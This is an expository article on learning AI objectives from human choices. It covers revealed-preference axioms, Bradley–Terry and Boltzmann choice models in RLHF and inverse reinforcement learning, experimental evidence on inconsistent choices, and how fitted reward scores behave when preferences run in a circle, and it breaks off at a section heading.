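# Learning AI Objectives from People Who Choose Inconsistently

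## How choices are turned into an objective, and what this assumes

Preference learning means inferring what people want from what they choose, so that a machine can pursue it for them. Companies that run recommendation feeds use clicks, and chatbot developers pay people to pick the better of two answers. Both use revealed preference, which is the preference an observer attributes to a person because of what they chose when other options were available. Stated preference is what a person says they want, in a survey, a rating or a written instruction, and it can differ from what they choose.

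Inferring an objective from a person's choices is most straightforward when the choices are consistent. It is much less clear what the inference should produce when they are inconsistent, meaning that no single fixed ranking of the options, as described, can explain them all.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting it. A log of the behaviour alone shows that the person smoked each day when they could have chosen not to. On the most direct reading they prefer smoking, and a system that serves this preference will keep them supplied with cigarettes. It will also correctly predict that they smoke tomorrow, but as Evans and colleagues point out, a model can predict behaviour well and still get wrong what the person values. The person may in fact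 prefer smoking and have only an idle wish to quit, but the log alone doesn't show whether this is so.

Economists spent several decades making the step from "smokes" to "prefers smoking" precise, and AI developers took over much of the result.

### Revealed preference and its axioms

Economists once explained purchases by utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure, though nobody knew how to measure it. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed to do without it, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) quotes him. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when another would have cost no more has revealed a preference for the basket they bought. Samuelson aimed to derive everything else from such comparisons, without referring to anyone's thoughts or feelings.

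Taken strictly, this means that the smoker prefers to smoke, and that a system that learned this preference made no mistake for the smoker to complain about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, economists have largely declined to follow Samuelson that far, and the prevailing view today is that preferences are something psychological, for which choices are evidence. Anyone who worries that an AI system has learned a false objective must also distinguish preferences from choices, because otherwise the choices would have nothing to misrepresent.

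Choices still have to meet a condition before they can reveal a preference. Samuelson proposed the condition that economists call the weak axiom of revealed preference: someone who picks x when y is available must not pick y over x on another occasion when both are available. Suppose apples cost $2 and loaves $1, and a shopper buys four apples and one loaf for $9. The next week the prices swap, and she buys one apple and four loaves, again for $9. Each week she could have bought the other basket for $6 and had $3 left over. She has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no utility function on which more food is better can account for this. A utility function here assigns a number to each option, higher for options the person prefers, and implies nothing about pleasure.

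The weak axiom rules out only direct reversals, so it permits longer cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Comparing boxes 1 and 2, the chooser notices only that box 1 has the nicer red ball, so she takes box 1. Between boxes 2 and 3, she notices only the nicer green ball in box 2 and takes box 2. Between boxes 3 and 1, she notices only the nicer blue ball in box 3 and takes box 3. She has never reversed a choice, since she has seen each pair only once. Yet a utility function representing her choices would need u(1) > u(2) > u(3) > u(1), which is impossible.

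Her inconsistency shows when she is offered all three boxes at once, because whichever one she takes, there is another that she chose over it when she saw just those two. According to lecture notes by the economist Alan Isaac, Amartya Sen generalized this in 1971 by showing that the weak axiom is enough on its own if it holds for every pair and every triple of options. An observer seldom sees every pair and every triple, so incomplete records require a condition on chains of choices.

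That condition is the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines it for any sequence of purchases in which each basket cost at least as much, on the day the shopper bought it, as the next basket would have cost that day. GARP requires that the last basket did not cost strictly more, on its own day, than the first would have cost that day. It therefore rules out cycles of any length in which at least one basket cost strictly more than the next would have.

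In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that nothing further is necessary. A finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if there is a continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function on which every purchase was the best the shopper could afford. One direction is easy, because a loop would force some basket to have more utility than itself. For the other direction, write x_t for the basket bought on occasion t and p_t for the prices. GARP guarantees that one can find a level u_t and a positive weight λ_t for each occasion such that, for every pair of occasions s and t,

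u_s ≤ u_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t).

The function U(x) = min over t of [u_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t)] then does the job.

Suppose a more consistent shopper buys one apple and four loaves when apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, then four apples and one loaf when the prices swap. She spends $6 each week, and the other basket would have cost $9, so her choices satisfy GARP. With both levels set to 0 and both weights set to 1, the recipe gives U = min(2a + b, a + 2b) − 6 for a apples and b loaves. Both of her baskets score 0, and nothing she could have bought for $6 in either week scores higher, so one can treat her as maximising U.

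U fits her purchases, but she may not actually maximise it. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) notes that many different utility functions may fit the same finite record. Here the inequalities also hold with levels of 2 and 0, which put the first basket above the second, or with levels of 0 and 2, which reverse that order. Her purchases therefore do not settle which basket she likes better.

Choices can also pass the test too easily in other ways. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function, which rates everything as equally good, fits any record of choices, so the theorem has to assume that more is better. Isaac adds that if a shopper's spending grows much faster than prices change, the budgets stop overlapping and the shopper cannot fail the test. The form of the condition is robust, though. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) compares Afriat's theorem with a 1966 result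 by Marcel Richter, which uses a different notion of what it takes to explain a choice but also rules out cycles.

Someone who smokes every day passes all of these tests. Their conflict shows up only if the record also includes a contrary choice, such as throwing the packet away one evening.

### Letting in chance

A single mistaken choice is enough to violate GARP, and people do make mistakes. In the late 1950s, the American psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a model that allows for them. It gives each option a probability of being chosen and requires the odds between any two options to stay the same whatever else is available. If someone choosing between tea and coffee picks tea twice as often, tea must remain twice as likely as coffee when juice is added to the menu.

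Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, restate the theorem that Luce drew from this. As long as every option has some chance of winning against every other, there is a number α for each option such that the probability of choosing a from a set A is

P(a from A) = exp(α(a)) / [the sum of exp(α(b)) over every b in A].

The exponential adds no assumption beyond constant odds. Any option can serve as a yardstick, with v(a) as the odds of choosing a over it. Because the odds are constant, the probabilities of any two options a and b are in the ratio v(a) to v(b) in every set that contains them. Probabilities must add up to one, so each option's probability is its v divided by the sum of v over the set. Writing v(a) as exp(α(a)) gives the exponential form and only changes the notation. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) observe in *A Characterization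 of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection* that economists know this rule as the multinomial logit model.

α summarizes how often a person chooses each option, but it may not measure what the person wants. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop the requirement that every option is sometimes chosen. They prove that Luce's axiom then describes a person who first narrows the menu to the options that are best by some fixed preference, as the weak axiom demands, and then picks among those at random with exponential weights. On their interpretation, a separate utility function determines which options remain, and α captures biases that break ties between equally good options.

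Machine-learning researchers put the value itself in the exponent. In their version, called Boltzmann rationality, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the option's reward. A reward function is the machine-learning counterpart of a utility function. It assigns a number to each state or action, and developers train a system to maximise the total. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance that they choose the best option approaches 1.

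Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue for this rule in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. Suppose an observer knows only how far, on average, a person's choices fall short of the best available reward. Of the probability distributions that match this average, the exponential rule has the greatest entropy, meaning that it adds the least further information. That seems a fair defence if the observer knows nothing else, but it is weaker for the smoker, about whom an observer may know a good deal more.

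With two options and β set to 1, the rule shrinks to the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of turning paired comparisons into scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If a chatbot's answer A has a score of 3 and its answer B has a score of 2, the gap is 1, and the chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. Reversing the calculation recovers the gap from the person's choices. If they pick A in 73 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 0.99, which matches the gap of 1 up to rounding. The choices don't reveal the scores themselves, because scores of 103 and 102 would give A the same 73% chance.

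A third answer, C, with a score of 1 also loses to B 73% of the time. The gap between A and C is then 2, so under the model A must beat C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit someone who chose at the same rates in the other two comparisons but chose A over C only half the time, even though their choices had never formed a loop.

For this reason *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls Bradley–Terry consistency strictly stronger than GARP. This is true of the scores, which can never form a loop, but not of individual choices. A person who follows the formula exactly, with these three scores, will still produce a loop about 13% of the time on one pass through the three pairs. A loop in the record no longer refutes the model, because a learner can attribute it to chance.

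If the smoker smokes on 95 of 100 days and abstains on 5, the odds are 19 to 1, and their natural logarithm puts smoking 2.9 points above abstaining. Because the model allows for mistakes, it treats the five days on which the person did what they wished to do as mistakes.

### Running the model backwards

Boltzmann rationality is a choice model, an assumed rule that uses what a person wants to predict what they will choose. Learning an objective means applying this rule in reverse to find which wants would have made the observed choices likely.

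In inverse reinforcement learning, the choices are a person's actions. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) uses a looser definition that omits the word "optimal", and many later methods assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational instead of optimal.

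Jeon and colleagues give the example of a direct route to a goal that crosses a rug. To add numbers to their example, suppose that going around the rug loses the person 1 point for effort. On one hypothesis, the person cares about the rug and loses 3 points for dirtying it, so the detour is 2 points better than the direct route. On the other, they don't care about the rug, and the detour is 1 point worse. The person takes the detour. With β = 1, the choice model gives that action a probability of 88% if they care and 27% if they don't. If an observer starts with even odds, the probability that the person cares rises to 77% after this detour and to about 91% after a second. A robot that has learned that the person cares will plan its own routes around the rug.

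The observer has to guess which options the person was choosing among, because the person was never given a list. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. For example, if furniture blocked the direct path, the detour isn't evidence of how the person feels about the rug.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, applies the same inversion to comparisons between answers. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe three stages:

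1. Developers fine-tune a language model on good example answers.
2. Annotators compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that gives every answer a score, by adjusting it until the Bradley–Terry formula makes the annotators' picks as probable as possible.
3. Developers train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that came out of the first stage.

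The second stage adjusts the reward model to reduce a penalty of −ln P for each comparison, where P is the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's pick. If the reward model scores A one point above B and the annotator picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the annotator picks B, the penalty is 1.31, and training pushes the scores closer together. The third stage maximises the average of r(x, y) − λ·KL, where r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, KL measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved, and λ is the weight given to KL.

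Nathan Lambert explains in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that comparisons are practical because people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Annotators often mark how much better it is on a graded scale, but almost everyone reduces the mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. The strength of a preference then has to be recovered through the Bradley–Terry formula, from how often one kind of answer beats another. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, removes the separate reward model. It keeps the formula, as Raheja and Pochhi point out, and so keeps its assumptions.

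### What the inversion takes for granted

RLHF data usually pool the choices of many annotators, who may disagree. Even if one person made every choice, the method would still rest on strong assumptions about their preferences. Lambert traces the use of a single score to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent any preferences that meet a few conditions. He tells his students that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF.

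Some apparent violations disappear once the observer describes the options better. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor stays for tea when the alternative is to go home. On the next visit the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, and the visitor leaves. The visitor's preference between tea and home seems to have reversed only if tea counts as the same option on both visits, and tea with a friend who has just offered cocaine is a different option. But if any change of circumstances can create a new option, no two choices are ever between the same things. No record of choices can then be inconsistent, and none can help predict the next choice. So a developer has to settle on a description of the options beforehand and hope that it matches the chooser's own.

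The strongest assumption is probably the one about mistakes. Standard methods hold β fixed, and Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) object in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that this treats every departure from the person's reward as uniform random noise. If the errors are random in the way the formula requires, more data will help, and over ten thousand comparisons the estimated gap will settle close to the true one. But systematic errors push the estimate in the same direction each time, so more data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong value. Inexperience causes a related problem. Boltzmann noise represents an inability to pick the best option, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) stresses that it does not by itself model someone who is still learning what they like.

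Between them, the axioms and the formulas commit a developer to seven assumptions about the person choosing:

- One stable ranking. This rules out tastes that drift during the labelling, or that take shape only when somebody asks.
- Transitivity. This rules out loops such as the one with the three boxes of ornaments.
- No effect of irrelevant options. This rules out the dinner guest in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy who politely leaves the last apple, but would take it if there were an orange as well.
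- Options described as the chooser sees them. This rules out a log that records "smoked a cigarette" where the smoker would have said "got out of the meeting for five minutes".
- Correct beliefs. This rules out someone who sets off for a noodle shop without knowing that it has closed.
- Consistency over time. This rules out the person in Evans and colleagues who plans to wait from day 30 to day 31 for $110 instead of $100, and on day 30 takes the $100.
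- Errors that are random. This rules out lapses that all lean one way, as the smoker's do.

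## Experiments on how consistently people choose

Psychologists and economists have tested these assumptions in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly by offering people small choices, often for real money, and looking for choices that conflict. They have found many conflicts, but they still disagree about how many are noise and whether the people who made the choices would want to change them.

### Scoring a whole set of choices

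GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so a single slip counts as much as complete confusion. In 1972 Afriat proposed a way to grade the failures, which economists now call the critical cost efficiency index, or CCEI. Take the shopper who twice spent $9 when the other basket would have cost her $6. An analyst can make the test more forgiving by multiplying what she spent by some number e, no greater than 1, so that basket x_i counts as preferred to basket x_j only if

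e · p_i·x_i ≥ p_i·x_j.

As e falls, fewer comparisons count, until no loops remain. The CCEI is the largest e at which there are no violations. The shopper's CCEI is 6/9, or 0.67, which economists often take to mean that she wasted up to a third of her money.

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) applied the index to the choices of 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households. Each participant saw 25 budget lines on a screen, one at a time, and clicked a position on each to divide points between two accounts. Just one of the accounts, each equally likely, would pay out, so only an equal split was free of risk. The computer then picked one round and paid €0.25 for each point in the winning account.

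The median score was 0.930 and the mean 0.881, according to slides by Silverman (2015), one of the paper's four authors. A quarter of the participants scored 0.998 or more, close to perfect, and a tenth scored 0.676 or less, about the same as the shopper. Younger, richer and better-educated people scored higher. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 percent more household wealth. Choi and colleagues had already controlled for income and education in that comparison, and adding further controls hardly changed the wealth gap. The score therefore probably reflects more than clumsiness with a mouse, but the result doesn't show that inconsistency reduces wealth.

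Choi and colleagues note that people may cope with a hard problem by adopting a simple rule, and that the ranking their choices then reveal may not be their true one. A high score does not rule this out. Someone who splits the points equally every time scores a perfect 1, whether they are very cautious or just want to finish the survey, and anyone inferring an objective from their choices could not tell from the score which was the case.

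### Choices that run in a circle

The index measures how inconsistent a person is but doesn't show why. To find out, experimenters design choices that test one assumption at a time. The best-known example, Tversky's (1969) *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tests transitivity. Tversky made up five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, with the odds rising by 1/24 and the payoff falling by 25 cents at each step. He printed the payoffs as numbers but showed the odds only as the black part of a disc, so that neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. He expected some people to choose by payoff between neighbouring gambles and by odds between the two at the ends. Their choices would then form a cycle, with each gamble chosen over the next but the last chosen over the first.

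Tversky tested 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each of them chose 20 times between each pair of gambles. The first participant chose each gamble over the next in the sequence 75%, 85%, 80% and 85% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the differences in value implied by these rates add up, so the participant should have chosen the first gamble over the last more than 99% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants had a cycle in their majority choices, and it was statistically significant for five by Tversky's test. One participant described the rule he had used almost exactly as Tversky had predicted it. When asked whether the rule could make his choices intransitive, he said, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

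Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that this shows intransitive preferences. They imagine a student who repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two meeting places. In 20 out of 30 choices for each pair, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center. She always picks whichever place is nearer to where she is teaching that day, so she has a consistent ranking on any one day. But she teaches in three different buildings, and a cycle appears when the student adds up her choices across days.

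A mixture of rankings can't produce just any pattern, however. Whenever someone ranks A above B and B above C, they must also rank A above C, and it follows that

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For the adviser, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3, which is exactly 1. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this condition to Tversky's eight participants, six broke it somewhere, but only one did so by more than chance could easily explain. The first participant passed. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 18 unscreened students, with updated payoffs and two more sets of gambles. One student clearly failed the test on both sets with cash prizes, and nobody clearly failed when the prizes were gift certificates. The test caught 77% of simulated choosers who did break the condition, so it was not especially lenient.

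Their model, which treats each choice as a fresh draw from a mixture of rankings, has its own critics. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, contrasts it with the method Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) used in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*. That method assumes that a person keeps one set of preferences through a block of questions but makes random errors. Even so, *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that later studies found few individuals with Tversky's pattern. But Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, describe a review of six replications in which many people's majority choices formed the kind of cycle Tversky predicted.

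These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a circular majority is exactly what the adviser's choices produce. The dispute is about whether anyone's preferences are circular at a single moment. That question matters a good deal to decision theorists, but much less when designing a machine that fits one fixed score to each option. Such a machine would give all three meeting places the same score, which would imply that the adviser doesn't care where she meets, even though she has a preference every day.

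People do seem to have momentary circular preferences if the options are peculiar enough. For example, suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, lottery B pays $1, $6 or $8, and lottery C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. The odds are 5 to 4 that A pays more than B, that B pays more than C, and that C pays more than A. Someone who always picks the likelier winner will therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A without making a mistake. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) built lotteries on this principle and found that circles could be the most common pattern, even after considering explanations that combine chance with transitive preferences.

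### Extra options, new wording and different questions

Luce's rule and the models derived from it assume that adding an option does not change the odds of choosing one existing option over another. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested this with decoys. One of their examples compares a 20% chance of $10 with a 40% chance of $6. The decoy is a 20% chance of $7, which is worse than the $10 lottery, and only one participant ever picked a decoy of this kind. But a decoy can make the lottery it resembles look better. Of the participants who had said they did not want extra options to affect their choices, 38% were affected by them at least once in four tests.

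The decoys didn't cause all of this inconsistency. In the same experiment, 46% of those who wanted to choose the same way every time contradicted themselves at least once when they saw the same pair of lotteries again. Comparing groups of people avoids this problem, because pure noise would affect both groups alike. In 1992 the psychologists Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky offered one group $6 or an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% chose that one, but the share taking the elegant pen rose to 46%. Under Luce's rule, an extra option can only reduce the shares choosing the others. But Shane Frederick, Leonard Lee and Ernest Baskin reported in 2014 that the effect largely disappears when people see or taste the options instead of reading numbers about them.

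Rewording the options can change people's choices as much as adding an option can. In 1981 Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, and 72% took the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. These were the same two options, but 78% took the gamble. Each person saw only one version, but if the two groups were alike, at least half of the people would have taken the certain option under the first wording and the gamble under the second, because 72% and 78% add up to 150%. The Many Labs project repeated the experiment on more than 6,000 people in 2014 and found the effect again, at roughly half the original size.

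People can also contradict themselves when the options and the wording stay fixed and only the kind of question changes. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets, each with a safe bet that would probably win a little and a long shot that might win a lot. The students first chose between the bets and later put a price on each one. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $5. Their preferences are then circular, because they prefer the safe bet to the long shot, value the long shot the same as $5, prefer $5 to $4, and value $4 the same as the safe bet.

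In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott reported experiments they had designed "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They went through a list of possible flaws, the most obvious being that the students had too little reason to think carefully. In one pair of bets, the safe bet gave a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the long shot gave an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. The two are worth almost the same on average, about $3.86 and $3.85. Participants who chose a safe bet priced the long shot higher 56% of the time when nothing was at stake, and 70% of the time when they played for real money. Those who chose a long shot priced the safe bet higher only 11% to 13% of the time, so carelessness is a poor explanation.

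Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do preference reversals disappear when we allow for probabilistic choice?*, found that the reversals persisted under a model that lets preferences vary at random. People's choices were fairly orderly when compared with one another, and so were their prices, but people seemed to think differently when choosing than when pricing. A learner that pools choices with valuations may therefore be mixing two orderly sets of answers that disagree.

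### The Allais paradox

When outcomes are uncertain, the standard theory requires more than a ranking. A person should value a gamble at the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, which is also how a reinforcement learner values an uncertain reward. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two choices to show that sensible people do no such thing. In dollars, the usual version is:

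- A: $1 million for certain, or B: a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- C: an 11% chance of $1 million, or D: a 10% chance of $5 million, with nothing otherwise in either case.

Many people choose A and D. Write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million, and set the utility of nothing at zero. Choosing A over B means that

u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅.

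Choosing D over C means that 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁. No values of u₁ and u₅ satisfy both.

Kahneman and Tversky found the same pattern in 1979 with smaller, imaginary sums. Of 72 respondents, 82% preferred 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. But 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400, and 61% made both choices.

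Unlike someone whose choices form a circle, a person who chooses A and D can have one fixed ranking of all four gambles, with A above B and D above C. But their choices break a rule called independence, under which mixing two gambles with the same third prospect should not change which one a person prefers. The person may be making a mistake, or the averaging formula may leave out something they care about, such as how it would feel to end up with nothing after turning down a certain million.

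### Sooner and later

People reverse some choices only because time has passed. In 1995 Kris Kirby and Richard Herrnstein offered people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, and varied the delay to both. When both rewards were far off, people preferred to wait for the larger one. As the delays shortened, 34 of 36 participants switched to the smaller one.

In a 1998 study, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked about 200 workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery the following week, then let them choose again a week later. The workers picked far more unhealthy snacks the second time. A few may have had an ordinary reason to change their minds, such as being hungrier than they had expected. But random error would have moved about as many people from chocolate to fruit as from fruit to chocolate, and far more people switched to chocolate. An observer would still have to decide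 whether the first choice or the second showed what a person wanted.

### Whether people stand by their choices

Leonard Savage, who gave expected utility theory one of its best-known sets of axioms, violated the theory himself when he first answered Allais's choice problems. After thinking it over, he reversed one of his choices and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck open their paper with his remark, and their main experiment examines whether other people also see such choices as errors.

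Nielsen and Rehbeck recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and showed them six rules as pictures with coloured circles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have a later choice made for them by the rule or to make it themselves. Around 85% chose to have the rule applied. As a check, the researchers also offered each rule in reverse, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C over A", and only about 10% accepted those. Participants then answered 33 lottery problems, which the researchers had picked to provoke violations. Those who had endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not endorsed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

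In the last stage, participants saw each rule they had endorsed beside the choices that broke it. They could change the choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. Over 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict standing in 37%. The totals hide large differences between rules:

| Rule | Endorsers who broke it at least once | Conflicts where they changed their choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
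|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way each time | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore extra options | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence (a shared outcome makes no difference) | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Never take a gamble with plainly worse odds | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the revised choices as better evidence of what people want, because by then people knew more. That is reasonable, but people may also follow a rule simply because it is on the screen. In an online version with 500 participants, which covered only independence, people changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the real rule and in 31% of conflicts with its reverse. Those who scored below average on a test of reflective thinking were about twice as likely to give up their choices as to give up the rule,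 while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If people revised their choices because they had come to understand independence, one would expect the more reflective people to do so more readily.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised their choices reliably more often for the real rule than for its reverse only with transitivity and ignoring extra options. For the rule of choosing the same way each time, too few people had accepted the reverse for the comparison to be very informative. Bayle and colleagues then tested the rule about extra options in a new online experiment with 451 people. The effect appeared again but was much smaller. On average, participants corrected 21% of their violations of the real rule and 7% of their violations of the reverse.

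They also cite older and newer experiments in which people kept making Allais's choices after hearing the arguments against them. These results fit the view that such people reject independence. They also fit Bayle and colleagues' other suggestion, that rules about mixtures of lotteries are hard to follow and some people never see that they have broken one.

A further experiment makes it harder to call even the simpler violations mistakes. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made people more likely to endorse the rules. They left out the reversed rules, called the real ones "choice assistants", and let all 237 participants reconsider everything, including choices that had broken no rule. They also made clear what each lottery would pay on the same draw. Average endorsement of the rules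 fell to 61%. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if they kept violating the rule and rejected it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either definition were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for transitivity too.

One of their problems shows why someone might stand by a choice that looks foolish. Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. The first adds a 42% chance of €9 and the second a 38% chance, so the first has better odds. But there is a 20% chance that the first will pay nothing while the second pays €30, and a person who would hate to miss that may deliberately choose the second. A record of amounts and probabilities leaves this reason out. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, when people resolved a conflict between their choices and a rule by changing one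 or the other, they changed the choices 79% of the time. Herweg and colleagues sorted their cases differently, so their figure of 30% is not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that presentation affects people's second thoughts much as it affects their first choices.

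## What the fitted objective becomes when choices conflict

A learner can still fit one score to each option when people's choices conflict. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry fit converges even when choices run in a circle, and that a developer who looks only at the resulting scores cannot tell that anything was wrong. The meaning of the scores depends on the kind of conflict and can be worked out from small examples.

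### A circle

Suppose one person compares three chatbot answers, A, B and C. She picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 80% of the time. A developer asks her about each pair 10 times, and her choices match these rates exactly.

Fitting means finding the scores that minimise the total penalty, −ln P for each comparison. Raising A's score a little lowers the penalty for each comparison that A won, at a rate of 1 − P(A wins), and raises it for each one that A lost, at a rate of P(A wins). Write n_AB for the number of times she compared A with B. The two effects balance when

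A's actual wins = n_AB · P(A over B) + n_AC · P(A over C),

and the same goes for B and C. The fit therefore reproduces how often each answer won in total, but not necessarily which answers it beat. Here each answer won 10 of its 20 comparisons, so equal scores satisfy all three equations. The model then predicts that she will pick either answer half the time in every pair, when the true figure is always 80% or 20%.

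Now suppose that the developer asks about A and B 30 times, and about the other pairs 10 times each. A wins 24 + 2 = 26 of its 40 comparisons, B wins 6 + 8 = 14 of 40, and C wins 10 of 20. C's equation puts its score exactly halfway between the other two. If g is the gap between A and B, A's equation becomes

30/(1 + exp(−g)) + 10/(1 + exp(−g/2)) = 26,

which gives g ≈ 0.71. The ranking is A, C, B. Moving the 30 comparisons to another pair changes it:

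| A with B | B with C | C with A | Fitted ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | all equal |
| 30 | 10 | 10 | A, C, B |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | B, A, C |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | C, B, A |

The person chooses in the same way in every row, so the ranking comes entirely from which questions the developer asked. It also predicts her choices poorly. In the second row, the model predicts that she will pick A over C 59% of the time, but she does so only 20% of the time. The predicted and actual rates are the same for picking C over B.

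*Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (Spearing, Tawn and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure with three players who always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. If rock meets scissors more often than the other pairs meet, the model ranks rock first. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version. Whenever the best Bradley–Terry scores don't exactly reproduce someone's choice rates, sampling the same answers in different proportions changes the gaps between the scores.

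In RLHF the proportions depend on the chatbot, because annotators usually compare answers that it has generated. If it produces A and B three times as often as C, and the developer draws pairs at random, A will meet B three times as often as C meets either of them. This is the case in the second row of the table, where the ranking is A, C, B. Suppose that each round of training leaves the chatbot producing the two highest-ranked answers three times as often as the third. The next round of comparisons will give the ranking C, B, A, followed by B, A, C and then A, C, B again. The ranking will never settle, however long the developer keeps collecting data and retraining. Real training is less tidy, but Munos and colleagues warn that a reward model from one round goes out of date in the next because the answers have changed.

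Sampling every pair with equal frequency prevents this. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores then rank options by their Borda count, a term from an 18th-century voting rule for the average rate at which each option wins against the others. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) reaches a similar result for unlimited comparisons, and adds that the rule is harder to see in practice because developers have few comparisons and train one network to score answers to many prompts.

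A Borda count is a well-defined objective, but the option that maximises it may not be the one the person would choose on reflection. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an example with three equally sampled pairs in which the fit ranks B above A, although A is the best option when the person deliberates. The scores also have too few degrees of freedom to preserve all the information in the recorded choices. Ten options form 45 pairs, each with its own choice rate, but the model has only nine free parameters to fit them, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains.

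### A circumstance missing from the record

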